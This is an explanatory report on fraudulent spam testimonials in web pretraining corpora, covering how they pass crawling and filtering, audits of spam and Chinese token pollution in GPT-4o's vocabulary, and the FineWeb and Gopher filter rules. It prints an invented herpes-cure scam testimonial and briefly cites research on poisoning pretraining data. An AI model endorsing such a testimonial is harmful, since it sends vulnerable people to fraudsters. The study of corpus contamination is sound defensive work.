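# Spam and fraudulent testimonials in web pretraining data and their effect on language models

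## What are spam testimonials, and how do they get into training data?

A spam testimonial is a fake story of a satisfied customer that a scammer posts on the web to sell a worthless or dishonest service. These testimonials usually advertise herbal cures for incurable diseases, love spells, winning lottery numbers, easy loans or the recovery of stolen cryptocurrency. Many appear in the comment sections of ordinary websites. Developers of large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) gather training text from many of the same sites, so some testimonials can end up in the training data.

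In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the program a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and adjusts the program's internal numbers, its weights, until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Nobody marks the text as true or false. As Baack explained in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), there is too much of it for people to label or even review. The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given and which, Baack warned, is very likely to reproduce problematic or unverified material from its corpus. Starting from the pretrained weights, developers then train the model further, for instance on example answers and people's ratings of its replies, to get an instruction-tuned model that answers requests.

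### From web page to corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit that has crawled billions of web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of the archive. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, and 100% of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Common Crawl deliberately does little cleaning and leaves the filtering to whoever uses the archive. It keeps hate speech, for example, because some researchers want to study it.

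A web page goes through six steps before it enters the corpus. First, a crawler, a program that follows links, downloads the page. Common Crawl's crawler favors domains that many other sites link to, so an advertisement left on a newspaper's or library's site is more likely to be collected. Text extraction then removes menus, code and layout and keeps the words. Graf and colleagues found that readers' comments are generally in a page's plain HTML, the code that a site sends to a browser, so an article and its comments are often extracted as one document. Next, in an English corpus, a language check removes documents that are probably not in English. Heuristic filters, which are fixed rules about things like length, repetition and blocked sites, remove more. A quality classifier, a small model, then scores the remaining pages by their similarity to text that the developers have chosen as good,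 and pages with low scores are removed. Finally, deduplication removes identical or nearly identical text.

Not all developers follow this order. In the Dolma 3 filters that Graf and colleagues applied, the heuristic rules run before the language check. None of the six steps in these pipelines checks whether the text is true. Baack thought the popular filtered versions of Common Crawl were simplistic because their makers had often focused on removing pornography and leftover menu text and had let other kinds of bad material through.

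Some spam is never crawled. Facebook and a growing number of other sites block Common Crawl from most or all of their pages, so a fake testimonial posted there is much less likely to enter an open corpus than the same text under a library's blog post.

### The kinds of spam

Web spam consists of pages and posts that people make to gain clicks, search rank or payments rather than to inform. An old form is the keyword-stuffed page, packed with search terms so that a search engine will rank it, or the pages it links to, higher. Spam blogs do this in bulk. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019), spammers often write these blogs with content-spinning software, which swaps words to turn one text into many, and some of the blogs pose as independent opinion about a product.

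*GEOHunter* (2026) maps a newer, related practice, a network of promotional posts meant to get clients into the answers of AI search tools. Its operators copy articles between platforms within minutes to hours. Of the posts whose titles the researchers compared, 14% had a nearly identical title on another account, compared with 0.09% of random pairs of titles on the same topic. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because each post had many chances to match and each random pair had only one, but the posts clearly use shared templates. The clients may well sell real goods. Testimonial spammers also post one template from many accounts, but for more harmful purposes.

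Comment spam is promotional text posted, usually by a program, in the comment sections, forums, wikis or guest books of other people's sites. Much of it is meant to raise a page's search rank by linking to it. Some of it is aimed directly at potential victims. The FBI's *Increase in Companies Falsely Claiming an Ability to Recover Funds* warns that people who have lost cryptocurrency may see advertisements for fraudulent recovery services under online news articles and videos.

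Fake reviews appear on shop pages and review sites. TruHeight, for example, sells supplements that supposedly make children taller. According to a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, TruHeight employees wrote several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website.

Other scammers target programmers. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes thieves who spread false technical documentation across GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium, all sites that developers trust. The documentation pointed to a scam address, a web address set up to steal money or data. A popular cryptocurrency trading platform had no official programming interface, so people who wanted to automate their trades had to look for unofficial ones. One of them lost about $2,500 after ChatGPT supplied the thieves' version.

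Fraud can also appear as news. The CFTC's *Don't be Re-Victimized by Recovery Frauds*, a notice from the US futures regulator, describes how fraudsters build a website with reassuring testimonials and top ratings. They then write a press release on how to recover from fraud, quote themselves in it as experts, and upload it to a cheap distribution service whose releases small-town newspapers post automatically. Some of these releases look just like the newspaper's other articles, and a few link to the regulator's own complaint form.

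These categories overlap, but a figure for one cannot be used as an estimate for another. A count of comment spam includes much advertising for real but unwanted products, and a list of scam addresses omits every healer who works only through WhatsApp.

### What makes a testimonial fake

The US FTC's rule on reviews and testimonials, attached to the agency's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), defines a consumer testimonial as a promotional message that people are likely to take for the opinion or experience of a real customer. The rule forbids businesses to write, create or sell testimonials that materially misrepresent whether the person exists, whether that person used the product, or what happened when they did. A consumer review, by contrast, appears on a site or page that exists at least partly to collect customers' evaluations. A story about a miracle healer below a news article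 therefore counts as a testimonial under the rule, not a review.

In this report, a "fraudulent testimonial" is a fake testimonial that promotes a worthless or dishonest service. The FTC rule also prohibits fake testimonials for good products, such as a made-up customer's praise for a blender that works well. The rule applies to businesses, including individuals who sell a service, and FTC staff say that ordinary consumers cannot be liable under it for what they write.

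The rule took full effect on October 21, 2024, and remains in use. As of the FTC's warning letter of December 2025, civil penalties were up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC has since finalized an order requiring TruHeight and its two principals to pay $750,000. *Consumer Reviews Rule*, from the legal blog Inside Privacy, reports that the Justice Department and the Illinois attorney general sued a firm called Premium Home Service in May 2026 over alleged violations of the rule and other laws. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that a federal court had temporarily halted Digital Forensics Corporation, which sold help to victims of sexual blackmail. The complaint alleges that the company paid Uber drivers to post fabricated testimonials with staged photographs, as Smalley (2026) reports for the news site The Record.

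### A testimonial taken apart

The following example is invented and includes no real people or contact details. Bold type marks the parts a spammer changes from copy to copy.

> My name is **Marta Quillby** from **Canada**. I was diagnosed with **genital herpes** in **2017** and I spent all my savings on drugs that did nothing. One night I read a comment about **Dr. Tavoquin** and the many people he has helped with his **herbal medicine**. I had doubts, but I wrote to him and he sent me a bottle by courier. After **two weeks** I went back to the hospital and my test was **negative**. Even my doctor could not explain it. If you are suffering like I was, do not lose hope. Contact him today by email, **tavoquin AT example DOT com**, or on WhatsApp, **555 0100**.

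The Tavoquin testimonial has the standard parts: a first-person story of trouble, money wasted on conventional remedies, a chance discovery, a moment of doubt, a named rescuer, a quick result with something resembling proof, and contact details. The same story can advertise a lender if a debt replaces the disease and a bank transfer replaces the bottle. In *Ghost Mystery Recovery Hacker Is a Scam*, the consumer-security site MalwareTips describes nearly the same sequence in an advertisement for a cryptocurrency "recovery" service, from the painful loss to the WhatsApp number. It also notes that the supposed victim omits details such as a police report or any record of the transaction.

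Spam testimonials are easy to find. The comments under Denver Public Library's *Skinwalkers Wendigos and Witchery Way*, a short Halloween piece on folklore, include a long run of stories about herpes cures, lottery wins, returning spouses and lost bitcoin. One lottery story appears at least four times word for word, and a story about a wife who came home appears at least four times with differences only in the punctuation and spacing of the contact details. Some of the spammers break up an email address or spell "Bitcoin" with a zero, presumably to get past filters that search for fixed strings. Many of the stories mention other people's comments that the writer saw online, so a reader who searches for the healer's name and finds more testimonials will think the story is confirmed.

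The same template appears on unrelated sites. A comment under a Portland Mercury news story thanks a healer "for his marvelous work in my life, I was diagnosed of" HIV since 2010. A comment under the blog post *Benefits of Papaya Leaves to Heal Dengue Fever and High Blood Pressure* (2014) has the same sentence with a different healer, herpes instead of HIV, and 2011 instead of 2010.

Some scammers copy less exactly. Over 101 days, *ScamChatBot* (2024) used decoy Twitter profiles to post 19,001 pleas for help with a lost account or cryptocurrency wallet. More than a third drew replies, from 11,769 suspected scammers. For the pleas about social media accounts, 2,239 of the 2,691 replies were distinct texts, though a changed phone number may be enough to make a text distinct. These replies were offers of help and not necessarily testimonials, but they come from the same kind of scam.

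False testimonials predate comment sections. *Ethical quandaries in spiritual healing and herbal medicine* describes them in healers' street-corner, print and electronic advertisements in southern African cities. The testimonials usually named the supposed client, and most gave an address in a well-off suburb, possibly to suggest that a poor customer could end up living there too.

### Why the prose matters

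A Bayesian spam filter, once the main defense of email, counts how often each word has occurred in known spam and in wanted mail to estimate the probability that a new message is spam. Brunton recounts in *Spam* (2013) how spammers responded by adding gibberish made from chopped-up novels and poems, hoping that enough ordinary words would lower that estimate. Random dictionary words had not worked well, because most are so rare that the filter had no evidence about them. The literary fragments worked better against the filters, but any human reader could see that something was wrong.

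A spam testimonial doesn't need this sort of padding because it tells a story in common words and natural order, with grammar no worse than in many honest comments. Readers can recognize it as false because they know that herpes has no cure and that spells do not pick lottery numbers, but word counts don't capture that knowledge.

A classifier trained on enough labeled examples would probably catch these testimonials, since "spell caster," "herbal" and "WhatsApp" in one paragraph are a strong signal. But pretraining pipelines mostly use their classifiers to rank pages by how closely they resemble good text. Repetition is another clue, but it is becoming less useful because spammers can now have a language model write a new comment for every page.

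### Presence, reproduction and endorsement

Suppose the Tavoquin testimonial appears under a newspaper article in Common Crawl's archive. Presence means the text is still in the corpus after filtering, which anyone can check by searching the corpus if the developer has published it. Reproduction means the model outputs the text, or names and addresses from it. A tester might give a base model the first two sentences and see whether it names Dr. Tavoquin. Endorsement means the model presents the service as genuine when someone asks for help or advice. For example, a woman writes that she has herpes and asks what to do, and the model tells her to contact Dr. Tavoquin.

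A model may be unable to reproduce a testimonial that was in its training data, because it may process the text once among trillions of tokens and retain nothing that a tester can extract. A model can also reproduce a testimonial without endorsing it, for example by reciting it as an example of a health scam. It can even endorse a testimonial's claims without having seen the testimonial in training. If a user asks whether Dr. Tavoquin is reliable, a model that tends to agree with its users may call him a respected herbalist, and it might do the same for any name. A chatbot with live web search may also find a testimonial that was never in its training data. The effect of pretraining data is therefore best judged from closed-book answers, which the model gives from its weights alone.

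Graf and colleagues study the presence of spam in training data separately from its effect on models. They estimate presence by inserting text into archived pages and running the filters, and they study effect by training separate models on measured doses of planted text. Their test compares the probabilities of two rival completions, so it can detect a preference too slight to make a model recommend anything. Chen and colleagues give commercial models ordinary programming requests and look for scam addresses in the code they return. A model that returns such an address reproduces it and, in practice, also endorses it, since the user receives it as a working part of the answer. However, the training data for commercial models such as GPT-4o is not public, so the presence of these addresses in it has to be inferred from the output.

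## How much spam is left after filtering?

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) started with 1.64 trillion tokens of English web text from Common Crawl. After they applied heuristic filters and removed duplicates, about 200 billion tokens were left, or 12% of the original. They then sorted the remaining pages into 24 formats. The format they call "Spam / Ads" makes up 2.2% of the corpus, or about 4.4 billion tokens. They also trained a small baseline model on about 29 billion tokens drawn at random from this corpus. At the same rate, its training text would have included about 640 million tokens of spam and advertising.

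This count was taken before applying any quality classifier, which would lower the spam share. It is also a count of whole pages, which matters a good deal for testimonials.

### One label per page

Labeling 200 billion tokens with a large model would have cost too much, so Wettig and colleagues trained a small classifier on labels from larger models. They gave Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the address and text of a page with descriptions of the 24 formats, and asked it to choose the best match. They shuffled the formats for every page, since models can favor an option because of its position in a list, and included five worked examples of difficult cases. This model labeled 100,000 pages, and a much cheaper Llama model labeled a million. The researchers trained the classifier, which has 140 million weights, on the cheaper model's labels first and then on 80,000 of the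 405B model's labels, and ran it over the whole corpus.

The researchers tested the classifier against the large model's labels, not human ones, and only on the 79% of pages where the large model's confidence in one format was at least 75%. The two models' labels matched on 91.8% of these pages, and on 80.5% for the format with the lowest agreement. When the researchers changed the order of the formats and examples, the large model's own label stayed the same on 97% of these pages.

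An error rate of this size matters more for a rare format than for a common one. If the classifier wrongly labeled just 1% of non-spam text as spam, that alone would add almost a full percentage point to the measured spam share, nearly half of the reported 2.2%. Spam that the classifier missed would lower the measured share. The true share could easily be 1.5% or 3%, even if everyone agreed on what spam is.

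The definition of "Spam / Ads" is also broad. It covers pages that are mainly spam or keyword stuffing; short advertisements for other pages, products or services; and pages with no apparent purpose. It therefore includes pages that aren't fraudulent, such as a short, honest advertisement for a plumber or a page of leftover gibberish.

Much fraud would be labeled as other formats. The large model was told to choose the most prominent format if a page had several, so if the Tavoquin testimonial appears under a long newspaper article, the page is labeled a news article and every token of the testimonial counts as news. The table lists the formats where a fraudulent testimonial or review could plausibly end up. The shares are from Wettig and colleagues, and the token counts are those shares multiplied by the corpus size.

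| Format | Share of corpus | Tokens | What could be in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 45.8 billion | A healer's testimonial posted as a page of its own |
| Product page | 11.5% | 23.0 billion | A sales page for a worthless cure, with invented customers |
| News article | 9.0% | 18.0 billion | A testimonial in the comments below a long story |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 16.6 billion | Testimonials among many other comments |
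| Spam / Ads | 2.2% | 4.4 billion | Keyword-stuffed pages and short advertisements |
| User review | 1.9% | 3.8 billion | Fake reviews of real or worthless products |

The personal blog row covers text by an individual who typically relates personal experiences and opinions, which is what a well-made testimonial imitates. The comment section row also covers discussion forums, because the models could not reliably tell the two apart. If 1% of the tokens in that row were comment spam, that would be 166 million tokens, none of them included in the 2.2%. Nobody has measured the real proportion, so this figure only illustrates how much the page labels could miss.

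We can also infer little from the 2.2% about how well the filters worked, because Wettig and colleagues did not label the raw 1.64 trillion tokens, so we don't know how much spam there was at the start. If 10% of those tokens were spam, the filters and deduplication cut spam from 164 billion tokens to 4.4 billion, leaving less than 3% of it. But if the raw share was also 2.2%, then 12% of the spam remained, the same proportion as for everything else, and the filters did not remove spam selectively.

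### Newer labels and a Slovak content farm

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) is a corpus of 24 trillion tokens, 120 times the size of the one above, with two sets of labels for page type. One set reproduces the 24 formats, so a researcher could repeat the spam count at that scale. The new count would have the same weakness, however, because each label still describes the page as a whole.

*propella-1* (2026) is a family of small multilingual language models that label documents on many properties, including how much commercial interests shape the text, on a five-step scale from none to pure marketing. This comes closer to describing a page that mixes information with promotion, such as a company blog. But the scale measures only how promotional the text is, not whether the product works or the customer exists. A fake testimonial that passes for a personal story might get a low rating, while an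 honest sales brochure is rated as pure marketing.

*RefinedGAW* (2026) uses labels of this kind to compare a corpus of German academic web pages with two broad German web corpora. About 4% of the documents in each broad corpus raised a content-safety concern, compared with 0.1% of the academic web pages. So the choice of sites makes a large difference, although "content safety" is a much wider category than spam.

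The clearest example of spam that got through a modern pipeline comes from a smaller language, Slovak, in FineWeb2, a multilingual relative of FineWeb that applies one filtering recipe to more than a thousand languages. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent search the 26.5 million Slovak documents for systematic defects. The agent could query the corpus and read up to 300 documents per run. When it found something suspicious, it wrote a rule to select all similar documents. A native speaker later judged a sample without knowing which rule had selected each document.

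The largest finding was a machine-generated content farm spread over 2,851 addresses on two free hosting services. Its 1,408,437 documents made up 5.3% of the corpus but held 12.3% of the words, because the pages were long. The native speaker judged 14 of 19 pages sampled from the farm defective, compared with 2 of 25 documents drawn at random from the corpus. If those 19 are typical, defective pages from this farm make up about 3.9% of all Slovak documents. The sample is small, so the plausible range is roughly 2.7% to 4.7%.

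The farm was nearly absent before 2022 but made up 38.7% of the documents from the first crawl of 2023, in January and February. An average over many years can therefore hide a single crawl with far more spam. In a small language, one operator can also produce a noticeable share of the available text, which would be much harder in English. The filters had no obvious basis for removing the farm's pages, which were in Slovak and were not near-copies of one another. Even with stricter thresholds for language and duplication, 86.6% of the farm's documents would have passed, compared with 52.0% of the other documents.

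Šuppa and colleagues also found adult keyword spam. Three overlapping rules each matched between 0.20% and 0.39% of the corpus, and the native speaker confirmed most of the sampled pages as spam. The researchers did not check whether any of this text was fraudulent. Their criterion for junk included fluent pages that exist only to place links or keywords, which describes web spam well but leaves out a testimonial posted under someone else's article.

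### Fraud in audits of harmful content

Another way to look for fraud is to search for harmful content rather than a particular format. Early audits of this kind concentrated on hate speech and sexual content. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, searched 5.8 million pages from a late 2020 crawl for only these two categories, which they chose as common examples of text that a model should not produce.

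Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, checked for a wider list of harms. They used GPT-4o to label three million pages, one million each from Common Crawl, FineWeb and C4 (an older filtered version of Common Crawl). GPT-4o rated each page as safe, "topical" or "toxic" for each of five harms, which were hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. A topical page discusses the harm, as a news report or a health guide might, while a toxic page promotes it. The toxic share was 4.1% in Common Crawl, 3.9% in FineWeb and 2.1% in C4.

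Fraud appears among the five harms only as an example within illegal activities, where the toxic pages include detailed guides to financial fraud. Toxic pages about illegal activities made up 0.8% of Common Crawl, 0.7% of C4 and 0.9% of FineWeb. Mendu and colleagues report that smuggling accounted for 47% of this material and hacking for 33%. If those topics do not overlap, everything else, including fraud guides, makes up the remaining fifth, which is less than 0.2% of pages. These guides are instructions for committing fraud, which are different from text that is itself fraudulent, such as a testimonial for Dr. Tavoquin.

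A herpes-cure testimonial might instead count as health disinformation, which the researchers put under ideological harm. The toxic share for that harm was 0.2% in Common Crawl, 0.5% in C4 and 0.6% in FineWeb, but the category covers much more than health, including conspiracy theories and political radicalization. The labels are also least complete for this harm. On a test set of 491 expert-labeled pages, GPT-4o found only 57% of those with toxic ideological content. Fake loan offers and cryptocurrency recovery services don't clearly fit any category in the scheme, so a labeler who followed it closely could call them safe.

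Toxic sexual content fell from 2.2% of pages in Common Crawl to 0.5% in C4 and 0.9% in FineWeb, and the researchers attribute the generally lower toxicity of C4 and FineWeb to filters that search for hateful and sexual words. The share for illegal activities hardly changed, as one would expect if the filters look for words, since a page that sells something illegal or untrue can use polite language. However, the three samples contain different pages, and a share can rise because the filters removed other material, so these figures don't show what fraction of each type of content survived filtering.

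A search index does not need fixed categories because the user decides what to look for. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb2, which a Swiss project had filtered for its own language model. They also indexed an English collection of educational pages from FineWeb and searched a sample of it. Their test searches used a dictionary of slurs and other abusive terms, a list of obscene words, and a list of false claims written by ChatGPT. They had no list of scam phrases, so these searches did not measure fraud either.

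The results count every hit, whether or not the page agrees with the phrase. A search for "vaccines cause autism" returned pages that make the claim, but one of the top results was a parenting site that plainly rejects it. A healer's name would be a better search term, because hardly anyone mentions Dr. Tavoquin except the people who advertise him and perhaps a few who warn against him. Searching for names could therefore give a count of testimonials, at least for healers whose names are already known.

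*Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) offers another possible way to measure how much spam survives filtering. It provides statistics on the sites in 96 Common Crawl snapshots, together with the page addresses in C4 and two other training corpora. A researcher could compare these with a list of known scam sites to calculate what share got past each set of filters. This would miss spam on legitimate sites, such as healers' advertisements in the comments on a library's blog.

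### What a vocabulary says about a closed corpus

OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's training data, but it does publish the model's vocabulary, the list of all the tokens the model can read and write. The list is derived from a large body of text and contains some traces of it.

Most developers build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which was originally a method for compressing files. It starts with the smallest units, finds the two neighbors that occur together most often, and merges them into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is as large as the developer wants, so a long string becomes a token only if it is frequent. In the text "loan loan load," split into single letters, the pairs *l-o* and *o-a* each occur three times, *a-n* twice and *a-d* once. The program merges *l* and *o* into *lo*, taking the first of the tied pairs, and then merges *lo* and *a* into *loa*.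 Because *loa* comes before *n* twice and before *d* only once, the third merge produces *loan*. "Loan" is now a single token, while "load" still takes two.

Real vocabularies start from bytes, and a Chinese character usually takes three. The program that builds the vocabulary also tends to split the text at spaces first, so that merges stay within a word. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so an entire advertising slogan can become one token if enough pages repeat it.

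In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) classified 773 of the about 1,660 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary with three or more Chinese characters, or 46.6%, as polluted. Online gambling accounted for 459 of the polluted tokens and pornography for 219, together 88%. The rest were related to video sites (47) or unofficial game servers (14), or were odd or meaningless phrases (34).

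The annotators were six experts and six university students, all native speakers. Many of the tokens look harmless, such as one that means "green grass" but is also the name of a pornographic app. When unsure, the annotators searched for the phrase on Google and labeled it pornographic or gambling-related if at least three of the first five results were. They defined pollution as undesirable, uncommon or useless content, which is broad enough to include "watch online" and "free video." Many illegal betting sites may well cheat their customers, but the researchers did not check which ones do. The 46.6% figure therefore covers polluted tokens, mostly advertising for gambling and pornography, and does not measure how many are scams.

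The figure is also a share of a list in which each token appears once, however often it occurs in the text. The figure therefore does not mean that nearly half of GPT-4o's Chinese training text was spam.

Other vocabularies looked much cleaner. The researchers trained a language model to label tokens as the annotators had, then ran it on vocabularies from other developers. It flagged 48 long tokens (1.0%) in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models and 17 (0.17%) in DeepSeek-V3's. Even these counts may be too high, since the flagged tokens include ordinary phrases such as "sex life" and "play games," and the name of a popular licensed game. The older vocabulary of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had none.

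### From a token's rank to its frequency

To get from a list of tokens to an amount of text, Zhang and colleagues used the order of the merges. Frequent pairs merge early, and each new token gets the next number, its ID. A low ID therefore suggests a frequent string. In most natural text, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, a regularity known as Zipf's law: the hundredth most common word occurs about half as often as the fiftieth. The researchers assumed a similar relation between a token's ID, *i*, and its frequency, *F*:

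*F(i) = eᵃ × iᵇ*

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line with a negative slope, *b*. To fit it, they built vocabularies from open corpora, where they could count every token. The points scatter widely, so they fitted three lines: one through the middle, with half of the points on either side, and one near each edge. The middle line gives a best estimate for any ID, and the outer lines give a range.

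To estimate the share of a category, such as gambling, they multiplied the estimated frequency of each token in the category by its length in bytes, added up the results, and divided by the same sum for all Chinese tokens.

To test whether a line fitted on one corpus would work for another, the researchers mixed Chinese web pages into four open corpora and used the range from each to predict token frequencies in the others. For three of the corpora, at least 96% of the true frequencies fell within the predicted range. For Dolma, an earlier version of the corpus described above, only 60% to 69% did. The method can thus be inaccurate when a corpus has an unusual mix of text, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how unusual the company's mix is.

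The method was also tested on mC4, a multilingual version of C4, where its estimate could be checked against a direct count. It estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese data was polluted, but the actual figure was 2.14%, so the estimate was about 46% too high. That is accurate enough to distinguish 2% from 20%, but not 2% from 3%. The estimates for individual categories were even less reliable.

The paper's best-known estimate is that web pages mentioning one Japanese pornographic performer make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. Her name in Chinese characters is token number 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and from that ID the researchers estimated that the name makes up 0.000085% of the Chinese training text. They then measured her name's share of the text on web pages that mention her, and divided the first number by the second.

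The two published numbers imply that her name makes up about 0.017% of the text on these pages, or one part in 5,900, so the researchers multiplied a very small estimate by about 5,900 to get 0.5%. If the pages in OpenAI's corpus mention her twice as often as the sampled pages do, the 0.5% falls to 0.25%.

As a check, they mixed such pages into the Pile, an open corpus, at a rate of 0.5% and built a new vocabulary. Her name came out as token 181,497, close to its real position of 185,946, and three fragments of the name were also near their real positions. Higher and lower rates fitted clearly worse. This shows the arithmetic is consistent. But the Pile is mostly English, and OpenAI's corpus may differ from it in ways that move every token up or down the list.

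The paper also reports that her name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese greeting. This seems to be a ratio of text volume, not occurrences. The greeting is token 188,633, and the two IDs differ by less than 2%, so the fitted line would give them nearly the same frequency. But the formula for shares counts bytes, so the five-character name gets a larger share than the two-character greeting at the same frequency. A fairer summary is that the two strings were about equally common.

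### Tokens that a model cannot repeat

Some models handle the polluted tokens much worse than normal ones. Zhang and colleagues asked several OpenAI models to repeat a token exactly. GPT-4o repeated 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens correctly but only 54.2% of the polluted ones, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 51.7%. When asked to explain the tokens, GPT-4o scored 88.0% on normal ones and 43.7% on polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which has the older, clean vocabulary, repeated every token of both kinds correctly.

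GPT-4o's failures with spam tokens could mean that OpenAI removed much of the spam after building the vocabulary and before training the model, rather than that the model took in a great deal of it. Developers can build a vocabulary from different text than they use to train the model. DeepSeek, for example, built the vocabulary of DeepSeek-V3 from just 24 gigabytes of text. Earlier researchers found that models behave oddly with tokens that were common in the vocabulary text but rare or absent in the training text, because the models had little chance to learn what those tokens stand for.

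Zhang and colleagues instead think that the spam was in the pretraining corpus but not in the text used for later training. In their tests, a model that received one polluted token often answered with others, and it could hardly have learned to associate them without seeing some of the spam pages. They also describe a Chinese news page in mC4 on which one gambling phrase occurs 67 times, in blocks above and below ordinary news. A system that gives each page one label would count this page as a news article, but training on text like it would teach a model that gambling phrases follow each other. The argument makes it likely that some spam reached the model, but neither it nor the vocabulary alone is enough to determine how much.

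For the same reason, the vocabulary is weak evidence about OpenAI's later corpora. As of August 2025, GPT-5 and the open gpt-oss models still used GPT-4o's vocabulary, so they would have the same 773 tokens even if OpenAI had since removed every gambling page from its data. The effects may still persist. In January 2026, users began to report that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had inserted Chinese gambling phrases into its output during ordinary coding work.

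### Chinese corpora in 2026

Some of the same researchers have since studied the corpora themselves instead of vocabularies. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) build a vocabulary from a small sample of a corpus and have a language model sort the tokens into the same categories as before, using search results as evidence. Because they have the text, they can count each token instead of estimating its frequency from its rank. In their tests, a 0.25% sample reproduced the category shares of the full corpus with an error of around 5%, and the work went about 148 times faster.

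Across 11 open Chinese corpora, the share of polluted tokens ranged from 0.50% in WuDao, which was built specifically for Chinese, to 83.38% in OSCAR, whose makers offer it as raw material for others to clean. Five of the corpora were below 1%. In mC4 the share was 25.41%, and nearly all of the polluted tokens were related to gambling.

Neither the 25% nor the 83% should be taken as a share of pages or of all text, because the researchers counted only tokens with three or more Chinese characters. Most ordinary Chinese words have one or two characters, while slogans repeated on thousands of pages tend to become long tokens, so spam is bound to be overrepresented among the tokens counted. The earlier paper reported 2.14% pollution in the Chinese part of mC4, and the new figure for the same corpus is more than ten times higher.

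The numbers are more useful for comparing corpora. CulturaX, which combines and cleans mC4 and versions of OSCAR, has a polluted share of 3.36%. Pornography fell from 76.10% in OSCAR to 0.15% in CulturaX. Gambling fell from 23.17% in mC4 to 2.45%, and it makes up most of the pollution that remains. This comparison is the closest any of these studies comes to a before-and-after measurement. It suggests that cleaning removes most spam, but removes commercial spam less completely than pornography.

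The amount of spam also changes from year to year. In Common Crawl's February crawls of Chinese pages, the polluted share on the same measure was 62.90% in 2023, 34.83% in 2024 and 79.52% in 2026. Gambling fell from 5.31% in 2021 to 0.21% in 2026, while pornography grew. The phrases also change quickly, so a fixed blocklist would soon be out of date. Of the 106,671 polluted tokens in the 11 corpora, 96.4% occurred in only one corpus.

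This method doesn't transfer easily to English testimonials because tokens in English vocabularies don't normally span the spaces between words, so "herbal medicine" cannot become a single token however often spammers write it. Zhang and colleagues ran a small comparison of Chinese and English for their 2026 audit and concluded that an English version would probably have to work with phrases or sentences. Even in Chinese, the method relies on strings that repeat across many pages, and a spammer who changes the healer's name in every copy leaves fewer of them.

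### The missing count

None of these audits, corpora or indexes includes a count of fraudulent testimonials. The closest categories are either much too broad, like "Spam / Ads," or unrelated, like guides to financial fraud. There is also no sound way to estimate the number from the broader spam categories, because nobody has sampled spam pages, comments or reviews from a filtered corpus and checked what proportion is fraudulent.

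Testimonials are probably rare as a share of documents, which makes their frequency hard to estimate from a small sample. Suppose one document in 100,000 contains a testimonial. A random sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 90% chance of containing none. A sample of a million, the size that Mendu and colleagues took from each corpus, would contain about ten, which is enough for a rough estimate. Researchers would also have to decide whether to count testimonials or documents, because a single library page can have dozens of testimonials in its comments.

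Labeling documents with a language model is inexpensive. Šuppa and colleagues measured the cost at $3.42 per thousand documents, or about $3,400 per million. But that price was for 400-character excerpts, and comments are usually at the bottom of a page, so counting testimonials would require paying to label the whole text.

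## Why do quality filters let some spam through?

A fluent testimonial can pass every filter in a pretraining pipeline, from the site blocklist to the quality classifier. The 109-word Tavoquin testimonial, for example, could appear both alone on a free blog and as a comment under a long newspaper article.

### Blocked sites

The filter that uses the least computation drops pages by address, before any program reads the text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of about 4.6 million domains, taken from a public collection meant for universities. Almost 99% of the entries are adult sites. Another 42,445 are in a category for phishing and malware, and 1,365 are online casinos. The list has no category for fake cures, loan scams or recovery services. The researchers also scored addresses for suspicious words, but their examples are nearly all sexual.

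On a sample of 832 million pages, the list matched 0.73%. The researchers checked the most frequent matches by hand and removed popular blogging platforms from the list. This was sensible, since those platforms have thousands of harmless pages, but it also lets through a healer's free blog on one of them. The comment under the newspaper article is even less likely to be blocked, because its address is the newspaper's.

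### Rules about the shape of the text

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes machine-generated spam as mostly lists of keywords, boilerplate and strings of special characters. To remove it, the researchers used rules from Gopher, an earlier DeepMind language model. These rules drop pages that are unusually short or long, repeat themselves, contain too many symbols, or lack common English words. Together with rules targeting individual lines, such as "3 likes" or a navigation button, they removed about half of the documents that had passed the language check.

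The testimonial passes three of Gopher's filtering rules because it is longer than the 50-word minimum, repeats no lines, and contains five of the eight common words on Gopher's list ("the," "to," "and," "that" and "with").

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, in *The FineWeb Datasets*, added three more rules for FineWeb. They compared over 50 statistics between a better and a worse version of an old crawl, drafted 16 rules from the differences, and trained small models to see which rules raised benchmark scores most. The winning rules remove a page if:

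- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation;
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines; or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together they removed about 22% of the tokens in a test crawl. As a single paragraph on a blog, the testimonial passes all three.

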